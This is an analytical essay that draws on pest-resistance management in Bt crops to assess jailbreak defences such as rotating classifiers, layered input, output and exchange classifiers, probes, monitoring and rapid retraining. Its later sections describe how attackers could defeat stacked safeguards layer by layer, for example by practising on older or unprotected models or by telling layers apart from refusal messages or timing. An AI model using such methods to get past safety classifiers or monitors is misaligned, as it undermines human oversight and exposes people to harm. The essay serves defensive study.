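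Rotating safeguards could also push attackers towards jailbreaks that work on every safeguard, as varied treatments favoured broader resistance in blackgrass and the wheat fungus. An attacker who knows about the rotation can score each candidate by how many of the safeguards it beats. Such jailbreaks may be harder to find or may produce worse answers, which would help the defender, but rotation doesn't slow an attacker who already has one.

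After the 2023 change to ChatGPT's safeguards, automatic rewording restored part of the old jailbreaks' success, typically within ten tries. This gives some idea of how long an unexpected change holds attackers back, but the test covered only one change, and the attackers adapted only by rewording. A proper test of changing safeguards would tell attackers how the system works, let them query every version and repeat their attempts, and compare the result with running all the safeguards at once. A defence that works only while attackers are unaware of it would probably not last long on a public service.

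### The weakest safeguard in the cycle

Rotation does take less compute than running every safeguard at once. Three classifier systems like Anthropic's first would add about 71% to a model's compute if they ran together, but only 23.7% if one ran at a time. Rotation can also reduce mistaken refusals. If each classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, three together could block up to 0.15%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Similarly, a full-dose pesticide mixture costs farmers more than rotation and puts more pesticide on the crop.

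The expense of developing the safeguards doesn't shrink in this way. Testing each of three systems for as long as red-teamers tested Anthropic's second one would take over 5,100 hours in total. Users would also find the service inconsistent, because a biologist could have a question answered on Monday and refused on Tuesday.

The safeguards are also unlikely to be equally good. Suppose that three classifiers let through 0.1%, 1% and 10% of harmful requests. A company that rotates them evenly lets through an average of 3.7%, which is 37 times as many as if it always used the best one. An attacker who can tell which classifier is running will wait for the weakest and succeed 10% of the time. Rotation would have to make jailbreaks much harder to find to make up for these extra failures. The weakest classifier might also give attackers practice that helps them against the others, much as the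 high-risk fungicide sped up resistance to the low-risk one.

A company that rotates safeguards should at least be ready to drop one that fails. In simulations from *Insecticide resistance management strategies for public health control of mosquitoes*, strict rotation did badly when the insecticides differed in quality, because it didn't allow the same insecticide to be used twice in a row. Once one of two insecticides had failed, the strategy ended even if the other still worked. A flexible version that could stay with the working insecticide generally lasted longer than using one insecticide until it failed and then switching to the other.

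Alternatively, the company could keep a second good classifier in reserve. Attackers can't search for weaknesses in a classifier they have never been able to query, so it would still be new to them when the company needed it. But it would protect nobody until then, and for requests about biological weapons, a company would probably do better to run both classifiers at once.

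## Stacked traits and layered safeguards

Running two classifiers on every request is like growing a crop with two toxins in every plant. Seed companies call any combination of engineered traits a stack, but a stack slows resistance only if it is a pyramid, in which at least two toxins kill the same pest. Maize with one toxin against caterpillars and another against rootworms is not a pyramid, because each pest has only one toxin to overcome. Companies began selling pyramids in 2003, and farmers in most countries that grow Bt crops have since adopted them. The results have varied widely, mostly for reasons researchers had predicted.

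### Redundant killing

An insect that resists one toxin in a pyramid still dies from the other, which entomologists call redundant killing. Suppose resistance to each toxin is recessive and one copy in a thousand of each gene is resistant. On a crop with one toxin, only insects with two resistant copies survive, or one in a million (0.001²). On a pyramid, an insect needs two resistant copies of both genes. If insects inherit the genes independently, only one in a trillion has them. Out of a billion insects, about 1,000 would survive the single toxin, but there would be only a one in a thousand chance that any survived the pyramid.

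Farmers rarely get odds that good. Tabashnik lists the ideal conditions for a pyramid, drawing on a 1998 work by the entomologist Richard Roush. Each toxin should kill nearly all susceptible insects, and resistance to one should give no protection against the other. Resistance should be rare and recessive, and refuges should be large enough. Plants that contain only one of the toxins should not be grown at the same time as the pyramid. *Evolution of Asian Corn Borer Resistance to Bt Toxins* gives a similar list and notes that earlier selection experiments had focused on ideal or nearly ideal conditions.

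The table shows how much each condition matters, using rough estimates of average survival for insects that resist only toxin A and insects that resist neither toxin. The estimates assume that toxin-free plants make up 5% of the total, that every insect survives on them, and that toxin A does not harm insects that resist it.

| Crop | Resistant to A | Susceptible to both | Advantage of resisting A |
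|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, killing 99% | 100% | 6.0% | 17-fold |
| A and B, each killing 99% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 1.2-fold |
| A and B, each killing only 80% | 24% | 8.8% | 2.7-fold |
| A and B, but 20% of A-resistant insects also survive B | 24% | 5.0% | 4.8-fold |
| A and B, but half the crop contains A alone | 53% | 5.5% | 9.7-fold |
| A and B, with no refuge | 1% | 0.01% | 100-fold |

Adding toxin B cuts the advantage of resisting toxin A from 17-fold to 1.2-fold, because B kills nearly all the A-resistant insects on the crop. Weaker toxins or cross-resistance restore part of the advantage. Planting half the crop with A alone restores more than half of the advantage, even though the other half still contains both toxins.

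Removing the refuge does the most damage, as it does with insecticide mixtures. Insects resistant to A then survive a hundred times as often as susceptible ones, just as they would on a crop with only A and no refuge.

### Broccoli and the diamondback moth

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2003), in *Transgenic plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance evolution*, tested the theory in a greenhouse. They used broccoli plants engineered to make the toxins Cry1Ac, Cry1C or both, and diamondback moths that carried resistance genes. About 10% of gene copies gave resistance to Cry1Ac and about 20% gave resistance to Cry1C. With random mating, about four moths in 10,000 would have had two resistant copies of each gene at the start. A farmer planting a new crop would expect resistance to be much rarer, so the plants faced a much harder test than they would in the field.

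After 24 generations, resistance to the two-toxin plants (the pyramid) had evolved significantly more slowly than resistance to single-toxin plants grown side by side (the mosaic). Resistance also evolved more slowly in the pyramid than in a sequence that began with Cry1Ac. An interim conference summary, *Plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance* (2002), reports that after 18 generations the frequency of resistance to Cry1Ac was above 0.5 in the mosaic and sequence cages, but 0.22 in the pyramid cages.

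A second experiment with the same kinds of plants and moths tested growing pyramided two-toxin plants next to single-toxin plants. Resistance to Cry1C was more common this time, at about 34% of gene copies. When the moths had both kinds of plant to feed on, both had stopped controlling them after 24 to 26 generations. When the moths had only two-toxin plants, few or none could survive on either kind.

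The single-toxin plants let the moths evolve resistance to one toxin at a time. A moth that resisted only Cry1Ac would usually have died on a two-toxin plant, but it could breed on a plant that contained Cry1Ac alone. As such moths became common, a growing share of the insects on the two-toxin plants needed only resistance to Cry1C to survive. The effect may be smaller on farms where resistance is still rare, because there are fewer resistant moths to breed on the single-toxin plants.

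Fall armyworms have also overcome toxins in steps. In *Resistance to dual-gene Bt maize in Spodoptera frugiperda* (2015), Santos-Amaya, Rodrigues and colleagues started with a field strain that already resisted maize containing the toxin Cry1F. They exposed it to maize with two other toxins, Cry1A.105 and Cry2Ab, and after ten generations larvae could complete their life cycle on that maize too. The new resistance was completely recessive. It did not protect the insects against another toxin, Vip3Aa, so a plant containing Vip3Aa should still have killed them.

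### Cotton in Australia and the United States

Australia and the United States both moved from cotton with one toxin, Cry1Ac, to cotton with Cry1Ac and Cry2Ab. Neither country had a high dose of Cry1Ac against its bollworms, so both lacked one of the conditions for a durable pyramid from the start. Tabashnik compares the outcomes in the two countries.

| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
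| Pests | *Helicoverpa armigera* and *H. punctigera* | *H. zea* |
| Cotton with Cry1Ac alone | 1996–2003 | 1996–2010 |
| Required refuge for that cotton | 70% | at least 4% |
| Response to Cry1Ac before the change | Still susceptible in 2004 | Resistant by 2002 |
| Cotton with both toxins | From 2004 | From 2003 |
| Years in which farmers grew both kinds | None | Eight |
| Later response | Susceptible to both toxins | Resistant to both toxins |

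Australia had capped cotton with Cry1Ac at 30% of the crop. *Characteristics of Resistance to Bacillus thuringiensis Toxin Cry2Ab* (Downes, Parker and Mahon, 2010) reports that the two-toxin variety replaced this cotton in the 2004–05 season and then made up more than 80% of the country's cotton. Growers could plant much more Bt cotton than before, but resistance to Cry1Ac alone was no longer enough for a bollworm to survive on it.

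In the United States, farmers began planting cotton with a second toxin, Cry2Ab, after some bollworms had become resistant to the first, Cry1Ac. Only Cry2Ab was then effective against these insects on two-toxin cotton, and for eight years they could also feed on cotton that contained Cry1Ac alone. Bollworms became markedly less susceptible to Cry2Ab only two years after farmers began planting it, so resistance to Cry1Ac probably gave them some protection against Cry2Ab too. *Transgenic crops* (2015), a news release about a study led by University of Arizona scientists, reports that American growers were spraying more insecticide against the bollworm despite planting two-toxin cotton extensively. In *Potential shortfall of pyramided transgenic cotton for insect resistance management*, Brévault, Heuberger and colleagues still expect two-toxin plants to last longer than one-toxin plants, but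 by a margin that depends on several assumptions.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the overlap, because the countries also differed in their refuges, their species of bollworm and how common resistance was when the second toxin arrived. American bollworms also encountered similar toxins in Bt maize. The 4% minimum exaggerates the contrast in refuges, though, because bollworms also breed on other plants. Researchers have estimated the effective refuge in Arkansas and Mississippi at 39%.

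*Isolating, characterising and identifying a Cry1Ac resistance mutation in field populations* calls *H. armigera* a "recidivist" for its repeated resistance to synthetic sprays, yet reports no field failures of Bt cotton in Australia, so the country's success was not simply due to an easier pest. The greenhouse experiment also supports a role for overlap, because it compared the same moths with and without single-toxin plants.

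Downes, Parker and Mahon (2010), in *Incipient Resistance of Helicoverpa punctigera to the Cry2Ab Bt Toxin*, found that genes for resistance to Cry2Ab had increased exponentially in Australian populations of that species over five years of two-toxin cotton. They were eight times as common in farming areas as elsewhere, which suggests that the cotton was selecting for them. The increase didn't last: according to *Resistance research and monitoring to enhance stewardship of Bt cotton*, a report from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, the share of resistant gene copies was 4.7% in 2008–09 and 0.6% in 2017–18, with no significant increase over the decade. The early rise shows that a pyramid can select for resistance even after a clean switch.

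### What a third toxin added

Both countries later added Vip3Aa, a toxin that generally binds to different sites in the insect's gut than the other two do. Australian growers switched to three-toxin cotton in 2016, while their bollworms were still susceptible to all three toxins, and it immediately made up 92% of the crop. American companies added Vip3Aa to cotton whose other toxins had already failed against many bollworm populations or had never worked well against them. Tabashnik describes this cotton as, in effect, a one-toxin product against those populations.

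Resistance to Vip3Aa was not especially rare in Australia. *Vip3A Resistance Alleles Exist at High Levels in Australian Targets* reports that the genes were present before farmers grew the cotton, and that earlier trial plots were too small to have selected for them. *Disruption of HaVipR1 confers Vip3Aa resistance in the moth crop pest* (Bachler, Padovan and colleagues, 2025) puts the frequency at 2.7% of gene copies in *H. armigera* and reports that it stayed relatively stable between 2009 and 2023. Estimates for the American bollworm were lower, at 0.65% in Texas and 1.49% in Louisiana. Yet the American bollworm is the species in which researchers have reported early warnings of resistance, although there had been no verified field failure as of 2025.

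Redundant killing helps to explain this. If Vip3Aa is the only toxin that still works and resistance to it is recessive, Louisiana's figure implies that about one bollworm in 4,500 can survive on the cotton (0.0149²). In Australia, CSIRO found that about 2.7% of gene copies in *H. armigera* gave resistance to Cry2Ab, so about one insect in two million would have two copies of the resistance gene for each of Cry2Ab and Vip3Aa. Resistance to Cry1Ac was much rarer, found in one of 640 gene copies tested, so roughly one insect in 800 billion could survive all three toxins. These are rough estimates, and the protection weakens late in the season as older plants make less Cry1Ac.

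In a yearly survey of Australian crop consultants, larvae reached the spraying threshold on an average of 10% of the two-toxin cotton area between 2005 and 2015, and on none of the three-toxin cotton area in its first two seasons. Bachler and colleagues link the continued rarity of resistance to redundant killing, refuges and the uniform use of three-toxin cotton, but call for more research into the causes. A fitness cost may also have contributed. CSIRO's *Validation and implementation of new molecular tools for Bt resistance monitoring* judges the national programme highly effective, even though the agency found many more genes and mutations that cause resistance than it had expected.

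Researchers can breed insects that resist three toxins at once. CSIRO did so by crossing *H. punctigera* strains that each resisted one. On flowering three-toxin cotton, 21% of the new strain's larvae grew into moths, compared with 37% on ordinary cotton. No larva with only one copy of each resistance gene survived on the three-toxin plants. In a separate experiment, researchers exposed *H. armigera* that already resisted Cry2Ab and Vip3Aa to a low dose of Cry1Ac. After 16 generations, one of two groups could tolerate about ten times as much Cry1Ac. In both experiments, the insects needed a laboratory to build up resistance one step at a time, an opportunity Australian farms had avoided giving them.

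### Anthropic's classifiers as layers

AI safeguards can also be redundant, since a harmful request has to get past both the model's own training and any separate classifiers. In the system Sharma and colleagues built for Anthropic in 2025, either the input classifier or the output classifier could stop an exchange. They compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

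Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so they built a more practical version. In automated tests using jailbreak attempts that were not in the classifiers' training data, the model refused 14% on its own and over 95% with the classifiers.

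These figures also show that the layers were very unequal in strength. About 86% of the attempts got past the model's own training, and fewer than 5% got past the complete system, so the classifiers must have stopped at least 94% of what the model let through. The system therefore resembled American three-toxin cotton, with one effective control providing nearly all the protection. Newer models may refuse more on their own, but a weak layer adds little protection however many other layers there are.

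Later testing found attacks that exploited the gap between the two classifiers. In some cases the request or the answer looked harmless by itself, and the harm was apparent only when the two were read together. Cunningham and colleagues responded by replacing the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer in the context of the request. It used 50% more compute, so they put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it to decide which exchanges needed a closer look.

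The final version, from January 2026, makes this first check with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while it writes an answer. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the scores from both.

| System | Compute, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found | Queries by red-teamers | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
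|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The one serious weakness in the final version took 30 hours to find, and nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak. Its participants had not fully broken the two-stage system either, but outside experts using automated tools had. If nobody in a reward programme finds a universal jailbreak, that is therefore good evidence about its participants but weaker evidence about the most capable attackers. The automated attack that Zhu and colleagues later tested got past Anthropic's classifier in nearly every case.

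Red-teamers also found too few weaknesses to rank the systems firmly. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four in the 198,000 queries they sent to the last system, but they found only one. That difference could be chance. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

The new design's reduction in compute is much clearer than its effect on refusals. Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older system refused only 0.073% of real traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison, so the new design may not explain most of the fall.

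### How the layers are connected

Two classifiers provide redundant protection only if each can block an exchange by itself. Suppose each misses 1% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either can block, the pair misses 0.01% of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks about 0.2% of harmless ones. If both must agree, the pair blocks almost no harmless exchanges but misses about 2% of harmful ones, twice the rate of either classifier alone.

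Anthropic's two-stage system is closer to the second arrangement. The second classifier never checks an exchange that the first classifies as harmless, so an attacker who fools either one gets through. Anthropic reduces this risk by setting the first classifier to flag exchanges readily, and it sends about a tenth of all traffic to the second. The design saves money, like using a cheap screening test to decide who gets an expensive scan, but it lacks the redundancy of a pyramid, in which each toxin can kill a pest that survives the other.

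In the final version, once the probe has flagged an exchange, the decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores, so a score that strongly indicates harm can outweigh one that mildly indicates safety. This doesn't exactly fit either arrangement. The whole classifier system and the model's own training, however, are redundant layers, because either can prevent a harmful answer. Knowing that a company has several layers of protection is therefore not enough to tell how much redundancy it has.

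### Layers that fail together

Redundant layers also need different weaknesses. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.01% (0.01 × 0.01). But if a fifth of the requests that get past the first layer also get past the second, they miss 0.2% (0.01 × 0.2), 20 times as many. The correlation between their misses is then only about 0.19, so two layers can look quite different in testing and still lose most of the benefit of redundancy.

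With 1,000 varied attempts, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of at least one success in the independent case and an 86% chance in the correlated one. Real attackers may do better still, because they can look for requests that both layers miss rather than choosing attempts at random.

Layers can share weaknesses through their training data or the software around them. Sharma and colleagues generated the training data for both classifiers from one written constitution, so both could have missed a type of harm that the constitution overlooked. In the 2025 test, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens, or word fragments, after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made it look as if one participant had found a universal jailbreak. Adding more classifiers would not have helped if the same software had delayed all their decisions.

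Toxins that bind to different sites in an insect's gut are like safeguard layers that rely on different information. Cry1Ac and Vip3Aa generally bind to different sites, and resistance to one usually gives no protection against the other. Cry1 and Cry2 toxins are less reliably independent, since weak cross-resistance between them is common.

The probe gives Anthropic some of this variety. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers tried to get harmful answers. The probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with one separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, and used less compute. The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the other classifiers, so in this case using different information was enough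 to make its mistakes more independent.

The test used a fixed set of old attacks, written by people who were not trying to beat this particular combination. Two layers that fail independently on such attacks may fail together once someone searches for a request that gets past both. Insects don't search this way, so two toxins that show no cross-resistance in the laboratory are more likely to stay independent in use than two classifiers whose failures show little correlation on old data.

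### Breaking a stack one layer at a time

The moths and the American bollworms overcame two toxins more easily because they could adapt to one of them first. This suggests that attackers could likewise adapt to one layer of a company's safeguards first whenever the company uses that layer alone elsewhere, though the classifier tests did not show this.

Attackers can need far fewer attempts if they can attack each layer separately. If one candidate jailbreak in 1,000 gets past each of two layers, and the chances are independent, an attacker who can only attack the complete system and learns only whether an attempt worked needs about a million attempts on average. Attacking the layers separately takes about 1,000 attempts for each, or 2,000 in total. This assumes that the two solutions still work when combined, which they may not. A disguise that fools a classifier may also confuse the model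 or lower the quality of its answer.

Companies create such openings for ordinary commercial reasons. A company might sell its classifier as a separate product, or protect an older model with refusal training alone while its newest model also has classifiers. If the two models have similar training, attackers can use the older one to practise against refusal training without facing the classifiers. Verified access can have the same effect. For example, someone with a stolen account for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue could practise against the model's own training without the separate safeguards.

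Attackers can also tell layers apart when they are deployed together. If the model refuses in its own words and a classifier replaces the answer with a standard notice, the attacker knows which layer blocked a request and can work on that one next. A company could show the same message in both cases, but the time before the refusal might still reveal the layer. A shared message would also make it harder for honest users to tell why the system had refused them.

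Under the Australian approach, a company would introduce a new combination of safeguards everywhere at once and withdraw the single-layer versions. The low cost of Anthropic's latest system makes this more practical than it was in 2025, since a company can afford to protect its less capable models as well. However, attackers can still use what they learned from the old versions, and a company can't withdraw an open-weight model.

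The timing of a new layer also matters. If a company adds a classifier when attackers can already beat the older layers, the new classifier is the only effective layer, as Vip3Aa was in much of the United States. Adding it while the older layers still work forces attackers to beat several layers at once. AI companies can also retrain a failing classifier before they add a new one, an option American cotton growers didn't have.

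Even a well-built stack of safeguards mostly delays the first jailbreak that beats every layer and does less to slow its spread. Mating can separate an insect's two resistance genes, so its offspring may not inherit both, but anyone who copies a jailbreak gets a way past every layer. The delay is most valuable where one success could be catastrophic, because the first working jailbreak may do the damage before anyone has copied it.

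## Monitoring, repair and shared responsibility

Refuges, rotation and pyramids delay resistance but seldom prevent it permanently, so someone has to notice it and respond. In farming, both steps can take years. AI companies could respond much faster, but only to jailbreaks they know about.

### Watching for resistance in Bt crops

American seed companies must check every year whether the main pests of their Bt crops are becoming resistant. According to EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants*, the companies investigate reports of unexpected damage from farmers and crop advisers, and collect insects from the field to test how well the toxin kills them. Investigating damage can help them find a local pocket of resistance before it spreads, while regular testing ideally lets them detect resistance before it causes any damage.

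Test results mean little without a baseline, a record of how susceptible the pest was when farmers began planting the crop. Damage in the field can also have causes other than resistance, such as late planting, the wrong seed or a different insect. *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops*, a July 2026 paper partly written at the seed company Syngenta, therefore links four states of evidence to different responses.

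| State | Evidence | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline susceptibility | Test results and crop damage are within the normal local range | Continue routine monitoring |
| Early warning | Repeated but unconfirmed signs that the toxin is working less well | Sample more insects, repeat the tests and check that farmers are planting refuges |
| Confirmed resistance | Repeated tests show a loss of susceptibility that is probably genetic | Enforce refuges more strictly, avoid repeated use of the same toxins and add other controls |
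| Practical resistance | Confirmed resistance, with repeated crop damage that matters to farmers | Restrict or replace the toxin across the affected area |

The framework divides what Tabashnik calls an early warning into two states, depending on whether repeated tests have confirmed the resistance. One damaged field is only a reason to investigate. A finding of practical resistance normally requires damage to verified Bt plants at more than one site or in more than one season, along with tests showing that the insects there are resistant.

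The response also depends on the stakes. Resistance in a minor pest may call only for further observation, but a modest change deserves early action if it threatens a widely used toxin that farmers can't easily replace. Under the framework, resistance to Vip3Aa in the American bollworm is an early warning overall, but it still calls for action before crop failures become widespread. Researchers have not yet tested whether classifying evidence this way leads to faster responses or keeps toxins effective for longer.

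Detecting resistance early can require testing a very large number of insects. If a share p of insects is resistant, a random sample of n insects has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including at least one resistant insect. For a 95% chance, researchers need to test 59 insects if 5% are resistant and 299 if 1% are. But when resistance is recessive, 1% of insects are resistant only once the resistant version of the gene makes up 10% of all copies (0.1² = 0.01). In the one-gene model with a 20% refuge, that leaves about five generations before the resistant version's share passes 50%.

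Researchers would have to test about 30,000 insects to detect the gene when it makes up only 1% of copies and about 30 generations are left. A DNA test would need only about 150, because it also detects the gene in rs insects, which are much more common than rr insects. However, it finds only known mutations.

### Whether monitoring comes in time

Nobody seems to have counted how often monitoring detected resistance before a crop failed. The nearest figures come from Tabashnik and colleagues' global record. By 2020, pests had become less susceptible in 43 of its 73 cases. In 17 of those 43, or 40%, researchers had found the change while the crop still worked. The 40% is not a detection rate, because researchers may also have caught some of the other 26 cases early, and the crop may still fail in some of the 17.

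In China's Yangtze River Valley, tests detected slight resistance in pink bollworms before anyone reported a failure of Bt cotton. But in Puerto Rico, farmers were already losing Bt maize when the unexpected damage led researchers to resistant armyworms.

Researchers can also look for resistance in the wrong place. Sappington explains that researchers in the United States sampled European corn borers each year in only three parts of the Corn Belt, where they expected selection to be strongest. Resistance instead appeared in Nova Scotia, where nobody had been monitoring. Maize fields there are small and isolated, so few susceptible moths arrive from elsewhere. By 2024, researchers had documented practical resistance to Cry1Fa in three Canadian provinces. Resistance in Manitoba, which is far from the other two, probably evolved separately.

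When a seed company finds a resistant population, it must try to contain the pests by promoting other controls and limiting use of the affected crop in the area. Changing the rules for the whole country takes longer. In 2018, EPA's scientific advisers suggested withdrawing maize with only one toxin against caterpillars. In 2020, the agency proposed phasing down this maize over three years and pyramids with only one working toxin over five, according to *Comments on EPA’s Draft Proposal to Improve Lepidopteran Resistance Management* (2020) by CSPI, an American consumer group. CSPI wanted sales to end within two and three years, respectively. EPA (2021) published its revised framework in December of that year, more than three years after the advisers met.

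### Why farmers skip refuges

Hennessy and Jia, in *Pest Susceptibility Commons in Agriculture*, describe a pest's susceptibility as a common resource, like a shared pasture. Each farmer who uses a toxin leaves less susceptibility for everyone else, and without special rules, anyone who can pay for the seed can use the resource.

Suppose that 100 equal farms share one population of moths. A refuge costs a farm $1,000 a year in lost harvest, but it keeps the toxin effective for longer, which is worth $5,000 a year to the 100 farms, or $50 each. A farmer who skips the refuge saves $1,000 and loses $50. If all 100 farmers skip it, each saves $1,000 but loses $50 for every missing refuge, or $5,000 in total.

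A single owner of all 100 farms would plant the refuges, because that owner would bear the whole loss. Similarly, Hennessy and Jia cite research suggesting that larger farms helped to end soil erosion in the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s, because much of the soil that blew off their fields would have damaged their own land. Weeds spread less than moths, so regulators have tended to assume that a farmer who breeds resistant weeds bears most of the cost.

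Hennessy and Jia distinguish two ways to protect the resource. A refuge rule limits how much of it each farmer can use, while high doses and pyramids aim to reduce the damage from each use. The United States combines the two, and EPA allows smaller refuges for pyramids because resistance to them usually evolves more slowly. EPA's rules for maize that produces toxins against caterpillars are as follows:

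| Type of maize | Refuge in the Corn Belt | Refuge in cotton-growing regions |
|---|---|---|
| One toxin | 20% | 50% |
| Pyramid, with a separate refuge | 5% | 20% |
| Pyramid, with refuge seed mixed in | 5% in the bag | 5% in the bag, plus a separate refuge |

The requirement is higher in cotton-growing regions because one pest, the bollworm, eats both crops and can be exposed to similar toxins in each during a single season. But in the south-east, EPA counts wild plants and other crops as the refuge for pyramided cotton, so growers don't have to plant one.

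Seed companies enforce the maize rules themselves. They educate growers, survey them anonymously and visit farms. If they find a grower without a proper refuge, they send a warning letter and visit again the next year. A grower who breaks the rules two years in a row can lose access to the company's Bt seed. DTN's *How to Save Bt* (2020) reports that EPA proposed cutting off both farmers and seed dealers sooner.

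Refuge compliance varies greatly by region. In an industry survey, the share of maize growers who planted no refuge fell from 16% in 2011 to less than 10% in 2012, according to Ag Proud's *Report shows increased refuge compliance in 2012*. Compliance was much worse in the South, according to figures CSPI takes from an EPA paper. In 2013, the best year there between 2011 and 2016, 46% of farms complied fully and 29% planted no refuge. In 2016, 7% complied fully and 46% planted none.

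Even if every farm that planted any refuge in 2016 had planted the full 20%, refuges would have covered only about 11% of the maize, assuming farms of equal size. In the one-gene model with 5% survival of rs insects, a rare resistance gene would then become about 40% more common each generation, compared with 20% under full compliance. Some pests find other refuges outside maize, but the calculation shows how much protection can be lost when farmers don't follow the planting rule.

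EPA's advisers found that growers generally knew the refuge rules but had other reasons not to follow them. Refuges took time and money, some growers thought them unnecessary, and good non-Bt seed could be hard to find. Growers were more likely to comply if they expected to be caught and punished. The advisers also saw a problem with leaving enforcement to seed companies, which don't want to antagonize their customers. CSPI proposed independent inspections, discounts on refuge seed, and fines for companies whose customers don't comply.

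Reported compliance is much higher in Spain, where 97% of 250 growers surveyed in 2024 said that they followed the rules, according to *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report*. That 97% includes 46 growers whose plantings were small enough to be exempt. The company responsible for the maize collected the answers, so they may be too favourable. Some of the eight growers who broke the rules said that they relied on their neighbours' ordinary maize, leaving others to maintain a shared resource.

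Mixing refuge seed into the bag gives regulators better compliance because growers can no longer choose whether to plant a refuge. AgWeb's *Refuge on the Rise* reports that the share of growers who planted only these mixes rose from 18% in 2013 to 47% in 2014. But a 5% mix is less effective than a separate 5% refuge, especially against pests that eat the kernels, because pollen from Bt plants can put toxin into the kernels of the refuge plants.

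### A social problem as well as a biological one

Gould, Brown and Kuzma (2018) argue that people mostly use pesticides as if new products will always arrive in time to replace those that fail, and warn that pests may evolve faster than companies can replace them. The obstacles they describe include economic incentives, politics and farmers' habits as well as genetics. *What Happens If We Run Out?* (2018), a summary from their university, NC State, puts the cost of resistance to American farming at about $10 billion a year.

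One proposal is to test each resistance management strategy on areas of thousands of acres or more, and to compare weeds and harvests there with those in similar areas that don't use the strategy. The size matters because insects fly between farms, so a trial on one farm can't show what would happen if a whole district planted refuges. Governments could pay farmers to take part, perhaps by redirecting existing subsidies.

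The weedkiller glyphosate shows what can happen when regulators leave resistance management to the market. Benbrook (2018), in *Why Regulators Lost Track and Control of Pesticide Risks*, recounts that EPA required resistance plans for Bt crops but not for glyphosate-tolerant crops, assuming that manufacturers would protect their own future sales. Syngenta later tried to arrange an industry-wide plan under which no field would receive glyphosate in more than two years out of three. Monsanto, which made the leading brand, refused to join, and the plan failed. A company that limited its own sales would have borne the cost alone, while its competitors shared the benefit.

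Benbrook believes that the plan could have limited or even prevented the spread of resistant weeds. This is doubtful because resistant waterhemp in Illinois was more common in fields where farmers rotated herbicides every year. The case is stronger evidence that competing companies struggle to cooperate than that the plan would have worked. Benbrook, who is openly critical of the industry, also describes how compulsory rules can weaken. When the early Bt rules appeared to be working, companies and growers pressed EPA to relax them, arguing that they were no longer necessary.

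### Repairing a safeguard after one example

A farmer whose toxin fails may wait years for a new one, but an AI company can retrain a classifier in days and deploy it to all users at once. In the earlier copying example, where a fifth of use is unprotected, 0.5% of users have the jailbreak after one round of copying and 38% after four. A company that blocks the jailbreak after the first round doesn't need a refuge to slow its spread.

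Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a company could repair a safeguard after seeing only one example of each new type of attack. They used six published types of attack and three language models, with a classifier that screened requests to each model. They had another language model generate 1,000 imitations of the example, aimed at various harmful requests, then retrained the classifier on the imitations and harmless queries.

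Retraining cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of variants that the classifier had not seen, such as the same method with a different disguise, by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12% of all the attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they added the full set of imitations. They also tried blocking attacks with rules that match patterns in the text, which worked well against similar attacks but noticeably less well against variants, as expected of a defence that depends on wording.

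The test used models and attacks from 2024, and Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, so it doesn't show how well the retrained classifier would work against attackers who probe it and adjust. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method might design attacks to exploit it.

The approach also assumes that the company can detect a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if too late to stop the answer. Failures are easier to detect in Bt crops, because surviving caterpillars leave visible damage. A successful jailbreak may look like any other conversation, and the classifier that missed it will probably miss it again in the records. The company therefore needs a slower or more thorough check, or a report from someone outside.

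Such checks take a lot of work when successful jailbreaks are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 contains a successful jailbreak, and that a monitoring program catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In ten million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 jailbreaks but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real. Staff or better programs would have to separate the real alerts from the false ones before anyone could retrain the classifier.

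Reports from outside also need checking. According to Anthropic, some outputs in the disputed Claude Fable 5 case came from another model. Similarly, a damaged field may turn out not to contain Bt plants.

Rapid repair suits harms that are small or slow to develop. A company has time to interrupt a project that requires weeks of help from a model, but repair comes too late when a single answer can cause great harm. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may try a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for dangerous ones, which would give the company an earlier chance to notice it.

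### Training guards against evolving attackers

A company can also try to improve its safeguards before real attackers find the weaknesses. Rapid Response and Piet and colleagues' weekly retraining both learn from attacks that someone has already used. *DARWIN*, by contrast, trains a guardrail against a growing pool of attack strategies. In later work, the attackers learn too.

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained four attackers and four guards against each other, all versions of one small language model. The attackers reworded harmful requests and the guards tried to detect them. Every 50 rounds, the researchers dropped the weakest version and replaced it with a mutated copy of a stronger one or a cross between two. They then tested the best guard on a separate set of prompts.

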